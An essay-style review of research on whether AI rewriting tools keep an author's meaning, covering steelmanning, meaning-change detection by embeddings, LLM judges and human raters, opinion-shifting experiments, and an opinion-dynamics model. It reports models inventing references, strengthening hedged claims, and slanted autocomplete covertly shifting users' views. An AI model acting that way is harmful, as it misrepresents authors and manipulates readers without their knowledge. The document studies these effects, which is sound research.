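Faithfulness is harder to test when a tool is asked to strengthen an argument, because some changes are intended. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked six openly available models to improve student essays and very short argumentative texts, then scored the results on 57 measures. Two of the models wrote barely readable text, so the analysis covers the other four.

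The models shortened the essays by roughly 5% to 37% on average, but made the very short texts about 40% longer. They used longer words and often merged sentences. The paper is inconsistent about whether sentences became longer or shorter overall. Scores for persuasiveness and coherence rose in nearly every case.

Those scores came from language models, so they do not show that any reader changed their mind. Huber and Niklaus also had two reviewers compare originals and improved versions without knowing which was which. The reviewers preferred the improved version 79% of the time and agreed with each other on 66% of the texts. If each had picked the improved version 79% of the time independently, they would have agreed on about 67% (0.79² + 0.21²). Both reviewers seem to have generally liked the AI's prose, but to have agreed little about which arguments it had improved.

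The paper concludes that the texts do not change semantically, but its measures cannot establish this. The 22 measures it classes as semantic cover how positive the tone is, as well as grammar, focus, coherence and the number of layers of supporting clauses, but not whether the original's premises are still there.

One of the collections contains student essays about self-driving cars, apparently the same ones Abdulhai and colleagues used. In an example they give, a grammar correction swapped a student's "perks" and "cons", the kind of error that could pass all three checks.

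A separate measure counted premises, and the number fell by 4.9 to 8.9 per essay in that collection. The program that counted them labels whole sentences, so it counts two premises joined by "and" as one. LLaMA 3.1, the model examined most closely, merged sentences 5.5 to 7.8 times per essay and deleted fewer than one sentence per essay. It therefore probably merged most of the missing premises into other sentences, though the count isn't enough to confirm that each one was kept.

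Reading a sample by hand also showed that LLaMA 3.1 invented further references where a student had cited sources, adding evidence the student never had. It left unchanged one student's poor premise that self-driving cars might be confused by GPS trackers and drive down stairs. Huber and Niklaus consider this a missed chance to explain the point or remove it. They are right if the aim is to give the student a better essay, but keeping the premise was the correct choice for a reader who wants to know what the student thinks.

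### Stating a view as its holders would

The Ideological Turing Test, which Bensinger prefers to steelmanning, is one way to check the second kind of faithfulness. Supporters of a policy would write their case for it, a model would write the same case, and other supporters would try to pick out the model's version. The judges should be supporters because opponents may find a caricature convincing.

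A model could fail by exaggerating what sets a group apart, or by giving its members better reasons than they have. Liu and colleagues' results may show the first failure, because GPT-5.4 usually turned a mild position into one that it later read as strong. But Liu and colleagues did not ask people who held the position whether they recognised the model's version of it.

Passing a test on one topic would be weak evidence that a model would pass on others. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which discusses using AI answers in place of human participants, warns that models can do well on one test of a concept and badly on another that a person would find easy. A match with human answers may also reflect material the model saw in training. A model might therefore restate the familiar positions on abortion well and still misjudge why people in one town oppose a bypass.

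A model could also sound like a typical supporter and still misrepresent the person whose argument it is rewriting. Most people who want Mill Lane closed may not care what the bus company thinks, but the resident who wrote the letter does.

### The dilemma of steelmanning

Even a better model would have to choose whether to keep the premise of the essay about the stairs. A steelman that keeps it is faithful but weak. Replacing the premise with, say, the difficulty of predicting how navigation software will fail makes the steelman stronger, but the student didn't make that argument. Enough replacements may produce a position that nobody in the debate holds.

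This matters when people act on the restatement. Suppose a congregation opposes a new casino because its members believe gambling is wrong. A model is asked to write their strongest case to present to a secular council, and it writes about household debt instead. The council offers to fund debt counselling and expects the objections to stop, but they continue because debt was never the reason for them. The steelman may have been the better argument against the casino, but it gave the council the wrong idea of what would satisfy the opponents.

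A tool can strengthen some arguments without changing the author's view, by putting the main point first, removing repetition, or spelling out an assumption that the author confirms. When the weakness is in the view itself, the tool has to choose between strengthening the argument and keeping what the author believes.

Defenders of steelmanning can reply that a labelled steelman misleads nobody. A text headed "the strongest case against the casino, which may differ from what opponents say" makes no claim about the congregation. This removes the main objection to publishing the text, as long as the label stays attached.

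However, an accurate heading doesn't make an invented reference true. A general warning also leaves readers to guess which premises are new, and someone who quotes a paragraph may omit the heading. A note beside the changed passage would be more useful, such as "Opponents object on moral grounds; the argument about debt has been added."

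## Can a change of meaning be detected

Putting a note beside each changed passage requires finding the changes. Researchers usually compare a rewrite with its source by counting shared words, measuring how close their embeddings are, or asking an LLM judge or human raters.

### Word overlap and embeddings

Changing "Closing the lane may reduce injuries" to "Closing the lane will reduce injuries" replaces only one word but makes the claim stronger. If injuries stay the same after the closure, only the second sentence is wrong. The two sentences share five of the seven different words they use, a Jaccard index of 0.71. A faithful paraphrase of the first sentence, "Fewer people might get hurt if cars couldn't use the lane", has an index of only 0.13 with it. A check based on word overlap would therefore rate the changed claim as closer to the original than the faithful paraphrase is.

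Searching for particular words doesn't reliably show how certain a sentence is. In a test that *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) describes, a keyword list flagged 547 sentences as highly certain because they contained words such as "always", "never" or "absolutely". A language model classed 223 of them (41%) as hedged or neutral. One speaker was "never absolutely totally confident", which the list counted as three signs of certainty. A keyword list can also miss doubt. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) repeats the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which expresses a lot of doubt without a hedge.

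Embeddings are unreliable for detecting even outright contradiction. Truong and colleagues used a strong embedding model, MPNet, to measure how similar other sentences were to "Global warming is real". "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, slightly higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real". After they retrained the model on sentences paired with negated and hedged versions, the score for the "hoax" sentence fell to 0.39 and the score for the "no doubt" sentence rose to 0.85.

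This training makes the model better at catching reversals, but not lost qualifiers, because it treats a hedged sentence as a near match for the plain one. The model should therefore place "I will probably go to school" close to "I will go to school". That may suit a search engine, but an editor checking for a missing "probably" needs the model to place them far apart.

Belem and colleagues had models make minimal edits that raised or lowered the certainty of 400 scientific findings. Raising it typically took two word changes and lowering it three or four, and the median embedding similarity between the original and edited versions stayed close to 1. A similarity threshold strict enough to catch such edits would also reject many good paraphrases.

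More specialised measures can raise false alarms too. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tested six automatic measures of whether a summary is accurate, using seven kinds of edit that preserve meaning. Some were highly sensitive to the change in wording.

### Scoring one text or comparing two

Programs that score the certainty of one sentence at a time detect lost certainty more easily than added certainty. Belem and colleagues tested a classifier that gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something, and only 0.999 when the findings "strongly support" it. The first score left almost no room for an increase. A small language model that scored sentences one at a time had similar trouble.

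Comparing the two versions directly worked much better. When the judge, gpt-5.4-mini, reasoned in writing first, it correctly identified 99 of 100 sentences with lowered certainty and 91 of 100 with raised certainty, but it recognised only 62 of 100 equally certain pairs as ties. Without the written reasoning, it identified fewer of the real changes (88 and 80) but more of the ties (73).

These were favourable conditions, because little in each sentence had changed except its certainty, and the judge knew to look for that change. An editor usually has to check a text in which nearly every sentence is new.

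### The same change inside a wider rewrite

Kaliutau tested whether a judge that rejects a changed qualifier still rejects it when the rest of the passage is different. He planted one change in each of 80 short English passages. Forty of the changes altered a modal word ("may" to "will"), 29 altered a frequency or quantity ("some streams" to "all streams"), and 11 altered precision ("roughly" to "exactly").

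Each passage then went to four AI judges under three conditions. In the first, the planted change was the only difference from the source. In the second, Gemma 4 31B had reworded the rest of the passage but copied the altered sentence exactly. The third used the same rewrites but gave the judges a checklist covering factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causes. Under the checklist, a change in certainty makes a rewrite unacceptable even if the gist matches.

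In every condition, each judge saw the source and decided whether the altered passage preserved its meaning, which it never did. As controls, each judge also assessed the source with only a heading added, which it should accept, and a flat denial of the source, which it should reject. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passage, out of the verdicts it completed.

| Judge | Change alone | Inside a rewrite | Inside a rewrite, with checklist |
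|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Kaliutau compared conditions using only the passages that a judge had completed in both. Rewriting the surrounding prose raised false approvals by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. No judge approved a planted change on its own and then rejected it inside the rewrite. The checklist cut false approvals by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM.

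Gemma judged its own rewrites, which might have made it lenient. But this can't explain the overall pattern, because DeepSeek had the largest increase.

### A judge that names the change and approves it

One of the passages begins, "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and gives the example of people who use zippers every day but can't explain how they work. The planted change replaced "often" with "always".

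DeepSeek rejected the change from "often" to "always" when it was shown in isolation, for "altering the quantifier and thereby the claim's meaning". It approved the full rewrite, although its explanation mentioned the change and called it "minor". When given the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite and pointed out a second change. According to the source, "much of what we 'know'" depends on other people's knowledge, but the rewrite extends this to our expertise in general.

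In this case the judge detected the change but accepted it. The basic instruction was to check whether the rewrite preserved the source's meaning, with no guidance on how strict to be, and many people would also say that a passage with one altered adverb means roughly the same thing. The checklist may have helped partly by defining how strict to be, not just by making the judge check more carefully. An editor who asks a model "does this keep my meaning?" leaves the model to decide how strict to be.

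It is hard to tell how common this is. Of the 166 false approvals of rewrites, 26 came with an explanation that contained both the original and the substituted word, and none of those 26 were Gemma's. This count is only a rough guide, because a judge may mention the words for other reasons or overlook a change.

### How far the result goes

Kaliutau's study has a single author and used one rewriting model, and one annotator chose the planted changes for their clarity. The study therefore can't show how often real rewrites contain such changes or how often judges miss them. The judges also weren't among the strongest models of late 2026. Five of the eight comparisons had fewer completed verdicts than planned, although every effect would keep its direction whatever the missing verdicts had been.

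The review of 24 rewrites found other changes besides the planted ones. These gave the judges more reasons to reject, which makes the rise in false approvals more striking. But they also make the checklist's success harder to interpret, because a judge could have rejected a passage for one of these other changes and still missed the planted one. In one reviewed case, the next sentence gave an exception to "always", so approving the passage may not have been a clear mistake.

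Kaliutau did not measure how often the checklist leads judges to reject good paraphrases, which is the most important gap. A judge that rejected every reworded passage would have scored perfectly on the altered ones. The control passages added only a heading and kept the source's wording, so they would catch only an extremely strict judge. Even so, GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of 77 such passages. Until someone tests the checklist on faithful rewrites, a rejection is better treated as a reason to inspect a line than as proof of an error.

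### What human raters do

Human judgement is the usual standard for automated checks, but people disagree too. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, instructed a model to reword scientific claims without changing the facts. Four language-technology researchers from the team then compared 282 of the rewrites with the originals. They saw the changed words highlighted but did not know the kind of rewrite.

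Raters said that the meaning had survived in 81.8% of 391 judgements. The figure was 90.0% when the model had only inserted a decorative word such as "notable", and 74.5% when its edits were meant to impress reviewers. Results varied far more between individual raters, with the most lenient reporting a change in 4.7% of their judgements and the strictest in 32.7%.

Two raters judged 109 of the claims and agreed on 78.9% of them. Much of that agreement would arise by chance, because both raters usually answered "preserved". Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. Gwet's AC1, a different correction that is better suited to lopsided answers, was 0.71, which Wu and colleagues describe as substantial agreement.

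The lower figure is more informative for an editor. The published percentages imply that both raters accepted 79 of the 109 claims, both reported a change in 7, and they disagreed on the other 23. Both raters found changes uncommon, but when at least one saw a change, the other agreed in only 7 of 30 cases.

The 81.8% probably overstates how well the rewrites preserved meaning. Wu and colleagues first excluded about a quarter of the cautious rewrites because they placed a hedge just before a number or comparison, such as "roughly 30%". If every excluded rewrite had changed its claim, the share of cautious rewrites that changed meaning would rise from about 22% to about 42%.

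Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. Raters who couldn't decide were told to ask whether any possible evidence would support one version but not the other, which is essentially the test of preserved content from the first section. Yet the guidelines list "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as equivalent, differing only in tone. A method that wins on eight datasets out of ten arguably outperforms its rival but does not do so consistently, so by the guidelines' test the meaning has changed.

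People agree more when a change is clear and deliberate. Three members of Belem and colleagues' team rated 150 pairs of sentences from their minimal-edit experiment. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.74 for pairs with raised or lowered certainty, but only 0.22 for pairs meant to be equally certain. The AI judge also had more trouble with the equally certain pairs.

### A procedure for authors and editors

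This evidence suggests a four-step procedure: list the argument's commitments before rewriting, compare them one by one with the rewrite, look for a case where the two versions have different implications, and return doubtful lines to the author. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and most tests of its parts used AI judges.

The checker should write the list before reading the rewrite, because a fluent rewrite can make a lost qualifier look unimportant. The list should cover the conclusion and how strongly the author holds it, the certainty, scope and conditions of each claim, and the reasons and evidence. Searching for hedging words can start the list but will miss doubts expressed in other ways. Kaliutau's experiment supports giving AI judges a general list of things to check. It did not test a list written for one particular text, or whether a list helps human checkers.

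The comparison has to run in both directions, checking the rewrite for each listed commitment to find what is missing, and checking the list for each of the rewrite's claims to find what the model added. Belem and colleagues' results support comparing single sentences side by side. For longer documents, they had the judge match corresponding claims first, but have not yet validated this method against human ratings.

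A model can help compare the two versions if the question is specific, such as "Is the second version more certain?" rather than "Is this faithful?" The question is also worth asking twice, with the order of the versions reversed. In Belem and colleagues' main tests on scientific findings, between 7% and 18% of pairs got conflicting answers when the order changed. They counted these pairs as ties, but an editor should treat them as doubtful. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check its own text against the intended position, but only for overall stance, so the check could have missed a dropped condition.

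For the third step, suppose a model rewrites the letter about Mill Lane as follows: "The council should close Mill Lane to cars at weekends, provided the bus company agrees, because the bypass has pushed up injuries there. The police logged nine last year." This invented rewrite reads almost like the original.

| Original | Rewrite | A case that separates them | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | Dropped | The resident has real doubts about closing the lane | Restore |
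| "Unless the bus company objects" | "Provided the bus company agrees" | The company never replies | Restore |
| Injuries have gone up "since the bypass opened" | "The bypass has pushed up injuries" | Injuries rose because a school opened nearby | Ask the resident |
| Nine injuries logged last year | The same | None found | Keep |

If the bus company never replies, the original still supports closing the lane, but the rewrite doesn't. The line about the bypass is less clear, because many readers would take the original to blame the bypass as well. Only the resident knows whether they meant that.

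The best evidence for searching for cases that separate a rewrite from its original comes from mathematics. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) checks translations of theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A translation can be valid and provable and still state a different theorem. The paper's program damages the original statement, for example by dropping a condition, then looks for test statements that distinguish the damaged version from the original and uses them to check the translation. This method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones, while an LLM judge caught 63.3% of the unfaithful ones.

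The program checks both what follows from the translation and what would be enough to prove it. The second check is needed because a strengthened claim still implies everything the original did, so checking only its consequences would miss the change. An editor can do something similar by imagining the letter without its condition about the bus company and asking whether the rewrite is closer to that version than to the original. A proof assistant can often settle whether one mathematical statement follows from another, but no comparable tool exists for a letter to a council. Wu and colleagues' raters had a version of this test and still disagreed, although nobody has measured whether they would have disagreed more without it.

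The last step is also untested, but the disagreement between raters is a good reason for it. The author can say what a line was meant to say, while a second editor can only offer another opinion. This would take some effort. If Wu and colleagues had returned every claim that either rater questioned, they would have sent back 30 of the 109. Kaliutau recommends keeping the original words next to the edited sentence, which makes each query quick to answer. A specific question, such as "Do you think the bypass caused the rise in injuries?", also makes it harder to approve a change without thinking than "Are you happy with this version?" If the author isn't available, as when someone restates an opponent's case, it is safest to quote the original wording of a doubtful line.

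## Experiments with people who write or talk through AI

Returning a doubtful line to its author helps only if the author can tell whether it still expresses what they meant. Many people would say that the author's approval is enough. On this view, someone who reads an AI rewrite and then publishes it has accepted whatever it commits them to, just as a politician who delivers a speechwriter's speech has to answer for every word of it.

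This defence assumes that writers notice when a text departs from their opinion and that their opinion stays the same while they decide. Experiments on people writing with AI cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Handing the essay to a chatbot

Alongside their essay-revision test, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the US to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to write with a built-in chatbot, GPT-4o mini, which they could use as they liked. Twelve of the 55 refused to let it generate their essay at all. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who said AI had produced less than 40% of their text and whose chat logs matched what they said. The other 27 were heavy users.

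A language model then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without AI were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be. The effect sounds bigger in the paper's introduction, where it is described as "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays". Heavy users' essays also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and essays written with AI contained about half as many pronouns.

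Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the results. People can evidently notice that a text doesn't sound like them and still approve it, so an author's satisfaction is weak evidence that the text says what they think. However, these participants were paid to answer a question someone else had chosen, and a resident writing about their own street would have more reason to object.

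The effect on neutrality is less certain because access to the chatbot was random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The fair comparison is between all 55 people with access and all 45 without. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group did, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%, half the published figure.

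A neutral essay may accurately reflect its user's opinion, since "it depends" is a reasonable answer to the question. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that these essays fail to convey their users' actual opinions, but the questionnaires they describe asked about AI, creativity and writing preferences, not about money.

### Suggestions that arrive mid-sentence

An author's approval is also less informative if the tool has changed the author's opinion.

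For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 Americans each write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. Hidden instructions made the model argue to some participants that social media is good for society and to others that it is bad.

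People with the assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue for the position the model favoured. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the model that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts. The model shifted posts by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to +1 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but still by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

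Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose views already matched it said the model's suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

After the writing task, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought of social media beforehand. The assistant shifted their answers by 14% of a standard deviation, although random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about equal. Some people may therefore have misremembered what they used to think. This matters for the approval defence because an author who checks a text against memory may be relying on a memory that the tool has already altered.

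Members of the same team have since run two preregistered experiments (with plans recorded in advance) with 2,582 people. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports the results. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

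In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, some saw autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing, and some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Autocomplete moved opinions towards the AI's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with writing unaided. That is about 12% of the scale's range, similar to the 9.4 points out of 100 for chatbot conversations in the UK experiments. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift.

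To avoid relying on memory, the researchers in the second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before having each one write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who received AI suggestions again moved towards the AI's side, while those of the control group did not. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

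It is less clear whether opinions shifted among people who rejected every suggestion. Dolan writes that they shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none. But Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which could mean only that the average across all participants shifted.

A suggestion could influence writers who reject its wording but take up its idea. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often began judging suggestions before they had worked out what they wanted to say, then built on the ideas they had just read. When a suggestion raised a topic, that topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The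 writers' own choice of topics may explain some of this link, because the model was continuing what they had already typed.

The writers in this study did not notice the AI's influence. They felt in full control because they could always edit the final text, which is the same reasoning as the approval defence. This reasoning gave them confidence but did not make them better at spotting the influence.

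### Why warnings failed

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote that the tool was biased and told others afterwards, and neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings have worked in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI system, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that chatbots persuade people less when people think the chatbots are politically biased. The tasks may explain the difference. In the study of AI error, people received recommendations that could be right or wrong, and some learned how often the system made mistakes. A suggested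 sentence about the death penalty can be true and still steer an essay, so a warning doesn't give the writer a specific error to look for. People can also recognise persuasion more easily in a chatbot that argues with them than in a system that finishes their sentences.

The autocomplete experiments used tools that the researchers had deliberately slanted, and measured opinions only in the short term. They show what a slanted assistant can do but do not measure how much ordinary assistants change people's minds.

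### How much approval is worth

A defender of approval could accept all these results and reply that people change their minds whenever they read something, and that if the author now believes the text, it expresses the author's view. This is a fair answer to one of the harms, since the author no longer has to defend a position they reject.

Residents who honestly stand by their AI-assisted letters can still pass on directional bias to readers. If one tool has nudged the writers of 500 letters the same way, the council will count the tool's slant as public opinion.

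An author's approval of an AI rewrite is probably more reliable when the author wrote a full draft before using AI, because the draft is a record of what they thought and, unlike a memory, doesn't change. According to Science News, Naaman asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. None of these experiments tested how many authors notice a change planted in a rewrite of their finished draft, so they don't show how much a draft helps.

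### Softer messages between opponents

The best case for softening comes from an experiment in which people wrote their own messages first. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which took place in October 2022 with 1,574 participants. Each live text chat paired an American who wanted stricter gun laws with one who didn't. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had a GPT-3 assistant.

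The assistant intercepted that person's first message of more than four words, and then a message on every second turn. It offered three rewordings: one restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, and one was more polite. The sender could choose any of these, edit the message or send the original.

People whose partners received at least one set of suggestions rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher on feeling understood and respected. They also scored 2.5 points higher on what Argyle and colleagues call democratic reciprocity, a willingness to respect opponents and hear them out. In chats that reached all four sets of suggestions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points, but only 44% of participants were in chats that long. The people using the assistant didn't rate the conversation any better, though their reciprocity rose almost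 as much as their partners'.

Softening the messages earned some goodwill, but neither side's views on gun policy changed more than they did in chats without the assistant. Argyle and colleagues had set out to improve the conversations without changing anyone's position. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effects.

They conclude that the assistant improved the tone without systematically changing the content, but they checked content only by topic. They used embeddings to sort the messages into clusters, such as background checks and school safety, and found about the same mix of topics before and after rewording. This test would miss a rewording that reversed someone's view of background checks, because the message would still be about background checks.

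The rewordings contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement, which is some reason for concern. Suppose someone types, "Background checks don't stop criminals, they just punish people like me." A politer version might be, "I understand why you want background checks, but I worry that they burden people like me more than they stop criminals." The new message concedes that the checks stop some criminals, which the original denies.

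Senders could reject such a change, and the paper reports that they accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. But its counts are hard to reconcile, because it gives 1,798 accepted rewordings and only 899 original messages that a rewording replaced. A high acceptance rate could mean that the suggestions were good, or that clicking to accept them was easier than deciding whether they were.

Another worry is sincerity. The partner felt understood partly because of words the sender had picked from a menu. If the sender didn't mean them, the partner formed a false impression of the sender, whether or not the argument about guns changed. Senders' own reciprocity also rose, which suggests that some came to mean what they sent. Williams-Ceci and colleagues suspect that expressing a view changes what the writer thinks, and the same process may have occurred here, with a result that most people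 would welcome.

### Statements drafted for a group

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system that drafts shared statements for groups whose members disagree. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second model uses each member's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots and selects the winners. Members rank the statements they receive and criticise the top one. The system uses their criticisms to write revised versions, which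 the members rank again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The researchers used the Schulze method to combine the rankings. It selects a statement that beats every other in head-to-head votes, if there is one. Suppose five residents discuss Mill Lane. Two rank closing it at weekends first, a three-month trial second and leaving it open third. Two have the opposite order. The fifth ranks the trial first, closing it second and leaving it open third. The trial beats each alternative by three votes to two, although it is the first choice of only one resident.

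Such a statement isn't presented as any one member's argument, which removes much of the risk of misrepresenting an author. Members approve it as something the group can accept, and they can change it through their criticisms.

In the 2024 study, which had 5,734 participants in total, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest: *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts it at just over 56%, where 50% would mean no preference. Groups were also less divided afterwards, so the process changed some people's views, unlike the assistant in the gun-control chats. The results held up in a demographically representative sample of the UK population. (*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) wrongly describes all 5,734 participants as representative.)

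On some topics in the representative sample, different groups' views shifted in the same direction. The groups may have found the same arguments convincing, or the system may have been biased in that direction. The researchers found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in participants' views, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a small effect.

They used embeddings to check how much each side contributed to the statements. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to each side's size, and the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. Since embeddings can place opposite claims close together, the members' own rankings and criticisms are probably a better check on meaning. But members never dealt with one another directly, so each could reliably judge only whether the statement was fair to their own view.

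Tessler and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements. People can easily approve a vague claim because it rules out very little. All five residents could endorse "the council should take safety on Mill Lane seriously", but the council would learn almost nothing from it.

The philosophical objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a 2025 argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. A group may achieve more by working out exactly where it disagrees than by agreeing on a vague sentence.

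*The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a later work, describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion that AI would help run, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, everyone in the group can approve a statement that still leaves out a substantial part of the public. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further than the Habermas Machine by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion take so much attention. But those steps also give people a chance to notice that a statement has misrepresented them.

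### Choices, alternatives and sides

| Experiment | Who chooses the wording | Alternatives shown | Did the tool have an assigned side? | Views on the issue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays on money (Abdulhai and colleagues) | The writer, with as much AI text as they like | Whatever the writer asks for | No | Not reported |
| Posts on social media (Jakesch and colleagues) | The writer, word by word | One suggestion at a time, or a new one on request | Yes | Moved towards the tool's side |
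| Essays on policy (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | The writer, who can accept suggested phrases | Suggestions as the writer types | Yes | Moved towards the tool's side |
| Chats on gun laws (Argyle and colleagues) | The sender | Three rewordings and the original | No | No extra change |
| Group statements (Tessler and colleagues) | The group, from statements the system has selected | Several statements, then revised ones | No, but it sought agreement | Moved closer together |

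Of these differences, the tool's assigned side has the strongest evidence of an effect. Jakesch and colleagues used the same interface for both slants and assigned each person a slant at random, and the two groups' opinions moved in opposite directions. It is much less clear whether showing several alternatives protects writers. The gun-control assistant offered more choices than autocomplete did, but it also had no assigned side and made suggestions only after the sender had written a message. An experiment would have to vary these features separately to show which ones matter.

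If a softened message gives the wrong impression in a live conversation, the partner can reply and the sender can correct it a moment later. Readers of a leaflet or a letter to a newspaper usually can't ask the author what they meant.

A tool with no assigned side may still favour one, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found when they asked models only to improve posts. Data from the gun-control experiment could help test whether a politeness assistant does the same, because Argyle and colleagues had both the original messages and the rewordings that replaced them. Researchers could score the stance of each original and its rewording, separately for supporters and opponents of stricter laws, to see whether the assistant weakened one side's case more than the other's.

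## Network models and audits of deployed tools

If a writing tool moves everyone's posts slightly in one direction, the average post moves by the same amount. The effect on average opinion is harder to predict, because people read one another's posts, adjust their views a little and write new posts, which go through the tool again. Tsirtsis and colleagues, whose editing test found that AI models push posts on most topics towards one side, used a mathematical model to estimate where average opinion would settle.

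### How opinions spread in the model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the original model in 1990. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In every round, they compromise between that starting opinion and the opinions the people around them are expressing. Researchers have applied the model to groups as different as book clubs and the countries negotiating the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

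In the new version, an AI system edits what each person says before anyone else sees it:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij f(x_j(t))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x_i(0) | Person i's starting opinion |
| x_i(t) | Person i's opinion after t rounds |
| λ_i | Stubbornness: the weight person i gives to their starting opinion, between 0 and 1 |
| W_ij | The share of person i's attention that goes to person j; each person's shares add up to 1 |
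| f(x) | The opinion readers see after the AI has edited a text expressing opinion x |

Without AI, f(x) = x, which gives the 1990 model. The simplest biased tool pulls every text part of the way towards one fixed opinion:

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

Here m is retention, the share of the author's opinion that survives the edit, and ν is the tool's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. The tool moves all other opinions toward ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare such a tool to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everybody and never changes opinion.

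The one-off bias, B, is how far a single round of editing would move the average text. If x̄(0) is the average starting opinion, then:

B = (1 − m)(ν − x̄(0))

The formula for the final shift in average opinion requires two simplifications. Everyone is equally stubborn, and each person has as much influence in total as everyone else, as happens when pairs of friends sway each other equally. Then:

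final shift = B × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

### A worked example

Suppose stubbornness is 0.3, retention is 0.8, the tool's neutral point is 0.7 and the average person starts slightly against a proposal, at 0.45. The one-off bias is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.45) = 0.05. The multiplier is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.7/0.44, or about 1.59. Average opinion therefore rises by about 0.08 and settles near 0.53, slightly in favour of the proposal, although nobody has offered a new argument.

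The shift builds over several rounds. In the first, people give 70% of their attention to posts that the tool has moved by 0.05, so the average rises by 0.035, to 0.485. In the second, people write posts from their new opinions, the tool edits those too, and the average reaches about 0.505. Each increase is 56% (0.7 × 0.8) of the one before, so most of the movement comes early.

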